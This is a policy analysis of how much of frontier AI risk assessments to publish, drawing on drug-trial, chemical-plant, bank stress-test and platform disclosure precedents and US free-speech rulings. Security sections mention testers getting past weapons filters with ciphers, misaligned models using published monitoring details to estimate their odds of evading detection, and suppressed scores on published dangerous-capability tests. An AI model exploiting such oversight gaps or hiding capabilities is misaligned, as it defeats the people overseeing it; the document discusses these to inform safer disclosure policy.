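To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It commits in advance to the outcome it will measure and the method of analysis, and later submits the results with raw data, which FDA statisticians check. Doctors mostly learn about the drug from medical journals, which publish only some of the trials.

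Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's verdict on each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with any matching journal article they could find. The trials included 12,564 patients.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
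| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read every article would have found that 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, were positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 positive, or 51%. Much of the difference comes from 22 unpublished trials with disappointing results, but the 11 trials in the middle row are more instructive for anyone drafting a disclosure rule. In each, the outcome chosen beforehand showed no significant benefit, and the article presented a different, favourable result as the main one. Nine of the 11 articles left out the original outcome.

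Turner and colleagues also calculated how far the drugs outperformed a placebo, measured in standard deviations. The average effect was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The published literature therefore inflated the effect by 32% overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs, though the drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's data.

The researchers could not tell whether companies had not submitted the negative trials or editors had rejected them. AI developers publish on their own websites, without an editor, so the 32% figure is not a sound basis for estimating how much their summaries make their models look better than they are. But AI developers are just as free as drug companies to choose which results to report.

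The bias in the journals later shrank. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. The inflation of the effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and to about zero when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. In the meantime, journals had begun to require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law had required companies to report results publicly. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major role, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway.

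Researchers could do the original study only because they had access to the FDA's files. For the eight older drugs, they used copies of reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Researchers couldn't do a similar study of frontier models in California, New York or Illinois, because the agencies there receive only summaries. They would also lack a list of the tests each developer had planned. Even the EU's Code of Practice doesn't require a company to register a test before running it.

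### What the full reports on oseltamivir changed

Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Roche's drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu). The US health department said the drug would reduce hospital admissions and save lives. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most such claims to a single 2003 article that pooled ten of Roche's trials. Eight of the ten had never appeared in full in a journal. The FDA knew of the same trials but had concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications, and it made Roche say so on the label.

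Doshi and colleagues were part of a team from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The team decided to work from clinical study reports instead of journal articles. Companies write these reports for regulators. They run to hundreds or thousands of pages and include the trial's protocol and analysis plan. In December 2009, Roche publicly promised the full reports on the ten trials "within the coming days". It then supplied about 3,200 pages of extracts and spent the next year and a half giving reasons for withholding the rest. It offered a confidentiality agreement that would have barred the reviewers from revealing that the agreement existed, and it questioned their objectivity. In April 2011, it told them that they already had all the detail they needed and that examining such detail was the regulators' job.

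The European Medicines Agency (EMA) could not do that job thoroughly. It lacked the full reports on at least 15 oseltamivir trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. California's rules on automated decisions carry the same risk, since officials can demand a business's full assessment but may never do so. A company can then truthfully tell the public that its analysis is available to the regulator, even if no official has read it.

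Roche changed its policy in 2013 and agreed to share 77 full reports. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), the resulting Cochrane review, drew on 107 reports about oseltamivir and a related drug. In adults, oseltamivir shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, had no significant effect on hospital admissions, and caused nausea in about one extra patient in 28. The reviewers concluded that the treatment trials did not settle the drug's effect on complications such as pneumonia, because none of the trials had defined the complications. A summary could easily omit that gap without containing anything false.

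Several of the same reviewers also tested how much the extra pages mattered. In *Risk of bias in industry-funded oseltamivir trials* (2014), Jefferson, Jones and colleagues rated 14 trials for risk of bias, first from the core of each report, which resembles a long journal article, and then from the full version with its appendices. Of the 62 "low" ratings, 34 (55%) became "high", and no "high" rating improved.

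The 55% figure partly reflects a change in the scoring. For the full reports, the reviewers dropped the "unclear" option and counted missing information as high risk, reasoning that documents that long should not have gaps. When they restored the option, only 12 of the 62 "low" ratings (19%) became "high", while 22 became "unclear" and 28 stayed the same. Another 14 ratings moved from "unclear" to "low". The reviewers also described their judgements as quite subjective. Even so, reading the appendices changed more than half of the "low" ratings under either method.

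The appendices also contained dates, but only one of the study reports included a protocol clearly written before the first patient enrolled. For the other trials, a reader couldn't confirm from the report that Roche had fixed its plan before starting. An AI developer that publishes a capability threshold together with a result below it raises the same doubt, unless it can show that it set the threshold before testing.

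Full reports can also make a study look better. *Diclofenac Potassium in Acute Postoperative Pain and Dysmenorrhoea* compared reports on trials of a painkiller, averaging 181 pages, with published versions averaging 13. It found that the trials were properly randomised and blinded, but that the articles left out so much about the methods that readers would have overestimated the risk of bias. Such omissions are common. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, an analysis of German drug assessments found complete information on 90% of the required items in clinical study reports and on 46% in journal articles. A careful AI developer that publishes only a summary may likewise get less credit than it deserves.

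Specialists kept arguing about oseltamivir after Roche's reports were released. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later meta-analysis, funded by a Roche grant, that found a benefit among patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza, whereas Cochrane had analysed everyone treated. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* then reused the released reports and again found no significant reduction in hospital admissions. Before 2013 the argument was about whether Roche would hand over the evidence, but now it is about which patients to count, and others can check the specialists' work.

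### What the European Medicines Agency now publishes

The European Medicines Agency has published clinical data since October 2016. According to its *Clinical data publication*, the published documents include a critical overview of the evidence, a factual summary, and the individual study reports with their protocols and statistical methods. The policy covers both successful and withdrawn applications. Anyone with an account can read the documents, although they don't include the full patient-by-patient listings.

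The EMA has more control over redactions than any agency has under the American frontier-model laws. It does not generally consider clinical data commercially confidential. A company that wants to redact a passage on commercial grounds must justify the redaction, and the agency reviews the proposal before publishing the final version. A black box with a red label marks each of these redactions.

This work takes staff, and the EMA has not always kept it up. It stopped publishing at the end of 2018 because of its move from London to the Netherlands, and the COVID-19 pandemic then extended the pause for most medicines. It resumed with new active substances in 2023 and widened the programme in 2025. That year it published 5,370 documents from 92 procedures (EMA, *Key figures in 2025*). The scope that Quigley (2024) set out for the agency in *Revised Scope and updated Toolkit* excludes generics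 and biosimilars (close copies of biological medicines). The European Commission's AI Office has a small evaluation unit and could also fall behind if it had to review every redaction.

Prompt publication matters more for AI than for medicines. The EMA aims to publish reports within 60 days of the decision on a medicine. Even a late report is useful because the medicine may stay on the market for decades, but a frontier model can have a successor within months.

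Trial reports also rarely help anyone hurt people, though they might expose a patient's identity or help a competitor. An AI risk assessment might help someone hurt people if it explains how testers got past a biological-weapons filter. The case for publishing trial data therefore applies to most of an AI assessment, such as the number of tests, the baselines and the reasoning, but not automatically to the details of a successful attack. The rules on chemical plants are a closer comparison for those details.

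### Why chemical plants' worst cases are in reading rooms

US facilities that hold large quantities of certain dangerous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plan's off-site consequence analysis estimates how far a toxic cloud, fire or explosion could reach and how many people live within that distance. Neighbours can use the plans to prepare for an accident or press the facility to become safer.

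The first plans were due in June 1999, and the EPA intended to put them online. Security officials objected that a searchable national database of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets. That August, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which temporarily exempted the consequence analyses from public-records requests and required the government to weigh the risks and benefits of releasing them. The Justice Department's April 2000 report concluded that posting the analyses online would increase the risk of an attack. The environmental data group EDGI (2026) cites that report in a comment on the EPA's latest proposal.

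The government settled on supervised access, under rules in eCFR's *Subpart B—Public Access*. Anyone may read paper copies of the analyses in at least 50 reading rooms across the country, but may not take them away or copy them mechanically. Visitors who show photo identification can read the analyses for up to 10 facilities a month, wherever the facilities are. The limit does not apply to facilities in the area where they live or work, or to those whose danger zone extends into that area.

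The monthly limit makes it hard to compile a national list. Roughly 12,000 facilities file plans, so one person would need about a century to read them all, though a resident could look up every nearby plant without reaching the limit. A hundred people could finish in a year, but they would all have to sign in. Local officials may tell the public what an analysis contains, as long as they do not reproduce the format of the plan or the EPA's database.

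The EPA may put some parts of the analysis online, including the statistical model, the assumed wind speed, the duration of the release and the safeguards considered. The permitted list does not include the quantity released, the distance the chemical would travel or the number of people within reach. Online readers therefore see much of the method but not the result, the reverse of what a frontier developer provides when it publishes only a rating. People can use a separate online tool to check whether a particular address might be in a danger zone, so they can learn what matters most to them without seeing the scenario.

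The reading rooms and the address tool were still available in July 2026, according to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*. The agency had taken down its public data tool for the less sensitive parts of the plans while it reconsidered what the tool should include, but people could still request that information. EPA's February proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would roll back much of a 2024 expansion of the accident rules and change the provisions on information availability. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). Federal rules require the reading rooms to provide the sensitive analyses, so the public had a firmer guarantee of access to those than to an online tool for the less sensitive parts.

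Nobody can tell whether the restrictions have prevented an attack, and having to travel to a reading room must put off some people with good reasons to read the plans. A quota helps with chemical plants because a list of them becomes more dangerous as it grows, but a quota of ten a month would achieve little for AI, where a single working method for defeating a weapons filter could be dangerous by itself. The more useful idea for AI is to separate the parts of an assessment by how dangerous they are and give each its own rule, instead of withholding the whole document because of a few passages.

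### Bank stress tests and the models behind them

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much the largest banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. For years the Fed published each bank's results but withheld many details of the models behind them.

The Fed withheld the details of its models partly to stop banks from gaming the test. Suppose two types of loan would both lose 8% of their value in a real recession, but the Fed's model predicts 8% for the first type and only 5% for the second. A bank that knew this could move $10 billion from the first type to the second. Its predicted losses would fall by $300 million, and its capital requirement might fall by the same amount, although the bank would be no safer. The Fed also worried that banks would copy its models instead of developing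 their own, so that every bank would miss the same risks.

The banks replied that they could not challenge a result without seeing how the Fed had reached it. Business groups sued in 2024, complaining that the opaque models made the results volatile and sometimes unjust (Hintze, 2026). On 24 October 2025, the Fed proposed to publish the models and take public comments on them. It would also seek comments on the annual scenarios and on material changes to the models (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). The documentation covers the equations, variables, assumptions and rationales (FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*). The Fed's governors approved the proposals six to one, with Michael Barr, the former head of bank supervision, voting against (Mondaq, *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*).

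The Fed released the model documentation with the proposals, but decided to run the 2026 test mostly with the 2025 models while it reviewed the comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). It finalised the 2026 scenarios in February with few changes and kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). A bank that rearranged its loans to suit the published models therefore could not lower its buffer in 2026, and there is no good evidence yet on whether publishing the models leads banks to game the test.

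The fear of gaming applies less directly to AI assessments because frontier developers write most of their own tests and already know them. The Fed, by contrast, writes the stress test that banks take, so publishing its models shows banks how they will be judged. Publishing a developer's tests could still help other developers train for them, but the banking argument applies best where a regulator or outside evaluator keeps its own test secret. It is a weak reason for a developer to withhold its own reasoning from a regulator.

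### Online platforms' redacted risk reports

The EU's Digital Services Act resembles the frontier-model laws more closely because companies assess their own products. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and children. An independent auditor then checks whether the company has met its obligations.

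Under Article 42, the company sends its risk report, a description of its safeguards and the audit report to the Commission and a national regulator. It must publish them within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove passages from the public version if they are confidential, or if publishing them would create significant security weaknesses, would undermine public security or could harm users. But it must then give the regulators the complete version and its reasons for the removals.

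Because the assessments are published only after an audit, the public waits a long time to read them. The first platforms completed theirs around August 2023, but most were not public until late November 2024, about 15 months later. With a similar delay for frontier models, people would often be reading about a model that its developer had already replaced.

In March 2025, a coalition of European civil-society groups that reviewed the first reports found that companies wrote mostly about harmful content posted by users and much less about risks from their own design choices, such as the algorithms that decide what people see. The reports also contained few figures that would let outsiders judge whether the safeguards worked, and little evidence that the companies had consulted affected groups. The coalition campaigns for stricter enforcement and could read only the public versions. Article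 42 does not require companies to mark what they have removed, so readers may not know whether a company removed its figures or never had any.

The Commission can find out, and its early cases suggest how it uses that ability. In April 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok for launching a scheme in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and later made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU. Because the missing assessment was itself a suspected breach, the Commission did not have to prove that the scheme was harmful.

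In July 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the online marketplace Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of evidence from its own marketplace. Officials had also analysed a mystery-shopping exercise, which indicated that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys and small electronics. They could tell from Temu's report that its evidence was too generic, but they needed the test purchases to show that Temu had probably underestimated the risk. An AI regulator can test a released model in much the same way, but to test a model that a company uses only internally, it would need the company's cooperation or a legal power to gain access.

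## What are the reasons for keeping the analysis from the public?

Developers and some independent researchers argue that publishing the analysis behind a risk assessment could help attackers, reveal trade secrets, let developers train their models for the tests, or discourage employees from writing frankly. These are predictions about what readers or authors would do. In the United States, companies also argue that some disclosure laws violate their constitutional right to free speech, and this argument can extend to reports that only a government agency will read.

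### Security

Suppose a company's testers find a way of phrasing questions that gets past its biological-weapons filter nine times out of ten. A complete account of the test would include the phrasing. Anyone who read it before the company fixed the filter could use it, and it might also work on other companies' models. The company could not take the document back, and a single malicious reader might be enough to cause a disaster. Most of the benefit of publishing the phrasing would come from a few specialists reading it, and they could do so in confidence.

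AI models might use such details too. Charnock and colleagues warn that information about safeguards could help "adversaries and misaligned models" evade them. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published account of how a company monitors its AI agents may end up in the training data of its later agents. An agent with web access could also look it up. If the account mentioned that staff review only one alert in fifty, a model could estimate its chances of misbehaving without being caught.

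Charnock and colleagues argue that a published assessment could plausibly help an attacker, but they don't cite an attack that began with one. The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring, because companies have mostly kept the most dangerous details out of their reports.

There is better evidence that safeguards improve when outsiders study them. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their filters. The testers found ways past the filters, including disguising requests in a cipher, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But all these people worked under confidential arrangements, so their success is stronger evidence for giving details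 to experts than for publishing them.

The best reply to the security objection is that it applies to only a small part of an assessment. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves in general, from safeguards such as filters and monitors, which catch particular violations. Describing the training rarely exposes a specific weakness, while describing a filter might. Even for a filter, a company can tell readers whether testers made 20 attempts or 300, how expert the testers were, how often they succeeded and whether it has fixed the problem, without explaining how any attack worked.

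Software companies often publish the details of a flaw once they have repaired it. That works for a filter on a company's own servers, but less well for an attack that also defeats other companies' filters, or for a model whose weights anyone can download, because people will keep running the vulnerable version.

A company that cites security may have a second motive. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress-test results because the results make their safeguards look weak. A reader who sees only the redaction cannot tell which reason applied.

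### Trade secrets

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, made the trade-secret objection in court in December 2025, when it sued to block Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), a California law requiring developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Publication permanently ends a trade secret, and the owner gets nothing in return, unlike an inventor who publishes an invention and receives a patent. The company therefore argues that the law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

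Risk assessments contain other valuable information, and Charnock and colleagues list how a developer divides its computing power, which models it built from which others, and signs of a new training run long before release. They also warn that if a developer reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals may feel compelled to speed up their own research, which could endanger the public. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about AI's effect on the company's research.

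xAI has not yet persuaded a court. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues, partly because of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. Other developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already published their summaries, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. They evidently did not expect this to ruin them. But AB 2013 asks only for a high-level summary, which a company can write without revealing much. The case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a law demanded computing budgets or research methods.

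Companies can often protect a secret by publishing less precise information or by delaying publication. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting computing power in normalised form. For example, a developer could say that the share of its computing power going to internal models had risen by half since the last report, without giving either figure. They also suggest that developers tell auditors and regulators how a new model relates to older ones, then tell the public after a short delay. Some developers already publish comparable information. For example, Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview, a model it had not released.

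A company loses little by publishing its research methods a year late, because methods in this field go out of date quickly. But by then the public may no longer need to know how risky the model was.

Legislators can reduce the risk of a property claim by announcing in advance that they may publish what companies submit. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered secret data that a pesticide maker had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. The company could have a claim for data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it had submitted knowing that the agency might disclose it. By this reasoning, California would have trouble publishing the internal-use summaries it now receives under a promise of secrecy, but could more easily publish future ones if it first announced that they would be public. The comparison is imperfect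 because Monsanto received a licence to sell its product in exchange for the data, and frontier developers need no licence.

### Gaming

A test becomes less informative once developers know the questions. On ordinary benchmarks, this can make scores too high. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, although the leading models showed little sign of this.

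A developer would prefer a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that correctly answers at least 50% of a set of questions about weapons. If it trains the model to fail the published questions, the score will drop, but the model may still know how to build a weapon. This can happen even if no one intends to cheat, for instance if the questions end up in a dataset for teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests.

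Evaluators can deal with this by publishing some of the questions and keeping the rest. Say they write 200 questions, publish a random 100, and find that a model answers 30 of the published ones and 60 of the others. If the model were equally good at both sets, its success rate would be about 45%, and the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be

√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.07

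The observed difference of 0.30 is more than four times that. A gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 50,000 tests, so the evaluators could be confident that something had suppressed the score on the published questions. They should also judge the model by its 60% score, which is above the company's threshold.

The objection is therefore a good reason to withhold some test questions and to replace those that have become public, but not to withhold the number of questions, who wrote them, the scoring method, or why the testers think a low score shows that a model is safe. The objection is also weak when developers write their own tests, as the comparison with bank stress tests showed.

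### Candour

People may write less, or more vaguely, if they expect outsiders to read the result. The vendors who filled in forms for American public agencies worried about this. The most detailed evidence comes from investigations of cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people in the field, including lawyers, investigators and insurers.

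After a cyberattack, a company often has a lawyer hire the technical investigators to help it claim legal privilege, which lets it withhold certain communications with lawyers, and documents prepared for a lawsuit, from an opponent in court. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers changed the investigators' work to protect this claim. They told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their direct contact with the company, and restricted who could see the conclusions, sometimes even among the company's security staff. In some cases they asked for no written report. As a result, the company lost much of what it could have learned from the attack.

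The lawyers had reason to be careful. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it an investigator's report on a breach of their data. The court ruled against the bank partly because the bank had shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and an accountant.

This research supports the candour objection, but it does not show that secrecy produces better reports. The companies were trying to keep their reports as secret as possible, and the steps this required were part of the reason the reports got worse. The reader they feared was a lawyer looking for evidence of negligence. AI developers have the same fear, and submitting a document confidentially to a regulator would not remove it, because a court might later treat the sharing as a reason to order the document's release.

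A more direct remedy is to restrict what people can do with a document instead of who can read it. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports on air crashes, but federal law prevents anyone from using them as evidence in a suit for damages. Plaintiffs can still use the facts investigators collected. A similar rule for AI risk assessments could protect an employee's frank opinion that a safeguard was too weak, while letting someone the model had injured use the test records. However, the Board investigates other people's accidents, so its authors risk less embarrassment than a developer's staff would when assessing their own model.

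Charnock and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that a company may avoid examining its own practices closely so that it has nothing unfavourable to disclose. Protecting authors from lawsuits would help only a little, because bad publicity would still hurt the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep some findings confidential, which may make companies more willing to cooperate. Vague requirements make the problem worse, because they let a company comply with less effort and embarrassment by investigating less. A law can instead specify which tests a company must run and which results it must report, so that a missing test is visible.

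A company can still be frank in a report it publishes, since Anthropic's August report included much that was unflattering. But Anthropic chose to publish such reports before any law required it, so its example is weak evidence of how a reluctant company would behave.

### How American courts review compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right of people and companies not to speak. A law that makes a company describe its products or their risks may therefore have to pass a court's review. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts use three standards to review such laws.

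Courts apply strict scrutiny by default to laws that dictate what someone must say. The government has to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive this test. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, of which advertisements are the clearest example, and requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. It covers requirements to make commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most of these requirements survive as long as they are reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

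A case can therefore depend on how a judge classifies the disclosure. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, twice decided that disclosures California required were not commercial speech.

The first case concerned the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. Before offering an online service that children were likely to use, a business had to write an impact assessment covering eight topics, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". It then had to plan how to reduce the risks before children used the service, and give the assessment to the state's attorney general on request. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued.

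In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) held for the court that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. California argued that a business could estimate the risk without giving an opinion on what was harmful. Smith answered with the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more material on the subject. The business can't decide whether this is a risk until it decides which material about eating disorders harms children. Smith applied strict scrutiny both because the act made businesses take a position on a controversial subject and because, by requiring them to reduce the risk, it made them act as censors for the state.

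California also pointed out that the assessments would remain confidential. Smith replied that the First Amendment can apply even if only the government receives the compelled statement. A legislature therefore cannot avoid the free-speech objection just by requiring that assessments go to a regulator instead of the public.

Smith wrote in the ruling that a duty to measure and report certain other risks "might not create a problem", and contrasted the act with a California privacy rule that made large businesses report how many requests they received to delete or correct personal data. The children's act was different because the risk in question was exposure to speech that the state disapproved of. Smith therefore called it "misguided" to think that the decision threatened impact assessments in general. Eric Goldman, a law professor who had filed a brief in the case, disagrees. In his blog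 post *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), he argues that the opinion casts doubt on other laws requiring risk assessments, including those for AI.

Three weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled on a California law about content moderation. The law required social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other categories. They also had to describe their policies on each and give figures on the posts they had flagged and removed. The state called this simple transparency about a product. The court replied that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but its "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind". It again applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting provisions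 would probably fail.

### Why opinions receive more protection than facts

A company that must say whether it considers a protest slogan to be hate speech has to take sides in a public debate, unlike one that only reports how many posts it removed. It will face criticism whatever it answers, and the state can use that criticism to put pressure on the company without ordering it to change its policy. The court in *X Corp.* also worried that if a statement counted as commercial merely because customers might find it useful, a state could make a company reveal its managers' political affiliations.

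The court suggested less intrusive alternatives. A company could say whether it moderates certain categories without defining them, or release a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them. The judges did not decide whether a law requiring either disclosure would be constitutional. Applied to AI, the second alternative would give the public some raw records but not the company's reasoning.

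The distinction is less clear in practice because courts have sometimes treated disputed scientific claims as controversial too. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts have struck down required warnings about the cancer risks of acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about them. Yet the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose people to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Scientists also disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, so a developer could cite the acrylamide and glyphosate cases to challenge a law like SB 53.

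### Rulings on AI disclosure laws since 2024

The xAI lawsuit over training data is the main test so far. California's AB 2013 lists twelve topics, including the sources of the data, its approximate size, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected it. xAI argued that California was exposing the data to criticism as an indirect way to influence what xAI's model Grok says.

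Judge Bernal disagreed in his order of 4 March 2026, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech because it helps people choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers, for instance, might check whether a model was trained on medical data. He saw nothing in the statute to suggest that California wanted to change the models' output.

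The judge was inclined to think the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the lenient *Zauderer* standard because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. With more evidence, the company might prove that such summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law requires more than it needs to.

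xAI appealed. California told the appeals court that information to help consumers choose a model is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more transparency about generative AI (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises it). The judges heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

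Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why the decision matters for risk assessments. If the judges apply strict scrutiny to a summary of datasets, companies could use the ruling against the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois. Even intermediate scrutiny would give them firmer grounds to sue, and a court could suspend a law for months while it considered the case. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win.

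xAI has opened a second dispute in Colorado. In April 2026 it sued to block a state law on AI systems that, it says, would force it to change Grok to reflect the state's views on diversity and discrimination, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026). That claim resembles the *NetChoice* case more closely than the California one does, because the company says the law makes it both speak on a contested subject and alter what its product tells people.

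### Is analysis harder to defend than a finding?

The 2024 rulings suggest that a law requiring only a final finding is no safer legally than one that also requires the analysis, even though it demands less. A finding such as "the risk is low" is an opinion, the kind of statement that courts protect most. The analysis includes facts, which are easiest for a state to demand, such as that a model answered 62 of 100 questions, that testers made 300 attempts to get past a filter, or that the filter was switched off for eleven months.

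A rule requiring companies to publish the reasoning that connects the facts to the finding is harder to defend than one requiring them to publish test results. A company's explanation of why it thinks a threat scenario is plausible, or why it accepts the remaining risk, resembles the "reasons" that the court protected in *X Corp.* But the reasoning and the finding are both the company's judgement, so requiring the reasoning is probably not much harder to defend than requiring the finding.

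Requiring any of this information is in some ways easier to defend in court than requiring the reports in the 2024 cases. A company can state whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon without giving its opinion on what children should read or which political posts are acceptable. SB 53 also lets developers use their own thresholds and methods, although the state defines which catastrophes count. Preventing mass deaths is a stronger interest than helping consumers choose a website, which would matter if a court applied strict scrutiny.

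Assessments of internal use are harder to classify as commercial speech. Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose a product, but nobody outside the company can buy a model that it uses only internally. The state would have to show a different connection to commerce or defend the law under strict scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, it would help that California keeps the summaries of internal-use assessments confidential. Confidential reporting still raises a First Amendment question, but a report to one agency is a smaller burden than a public statement, so the state could more plausibly argue that the law is narrowly tailored.

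A court could still strike down a duty to disclose the whole analysis because it asks for too much. Under intermediate scrutiny, every additional item gives a company another chance to argue that the law is "more extensive than necessary". Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, connect them to a product or its development, and avoid imposing the government's view of a disputed subject. For risk assessments, this favours requiring a specific list of test methods and results over a general demand that companies explain their thinking. A regulator can draw its own conclusion from those methods and results, even if a court strikes down the duty to publish the company's conclusion.

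### Two proposals for sorting the information

Most of the objections apply only to some items, so two groups of researchers have proposed ways to divide a report on internally used models. The public often knows little about these models. For example, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

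Charnock and colleagues separate what the public sees from what regulators see mainly by level of detail. For each of four categories (capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance), they suggest a general account for the public and a more detailed one for regulators and trusted third parties. If a company will not answer all their questions, they would start with four: which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond, how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, which safeguards it uses, and what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

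A company could answer the fourth question with a number that informs the public without giving away a secret. If it reported that experts had reviewed 90% of changes in January and 40% in June, readers would learn that its models were doing far more unsupervised work on their successors, while competitors would learn almost nothing about how to build a model.

Maheshwari and colleagues' guide offers companies a single format that would satisfy the Californian, New York and European rules on internal use. It lists indicators for each combination of two threats and three risk factors. The indicators for one of the threats, insiders such as an employee who misuses or steals a model, are primarily for confidential submission to regulators. Publishing them could show a thief or a foreign intelligence service which controls were weak and whom to approach.

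| Proposal and type of information | Publish | Share in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues: capabilities | Benchmark scores; how internal models differ from public ones; general trends in computing use; how models are related, after a short delay | Detailed computing figures; how models are related, before release |
| Charnock and colleagues: usage | The kinds of task, in general terms | Where in the training process the company uses the models, and how much they do unsupervised |
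| Charnock and colleagues: safeguards | Alignment training; a general or redacted account of monitoring and other safeguards | Details of filters and monitors; weaknesses found in stress tests; protections against theft |
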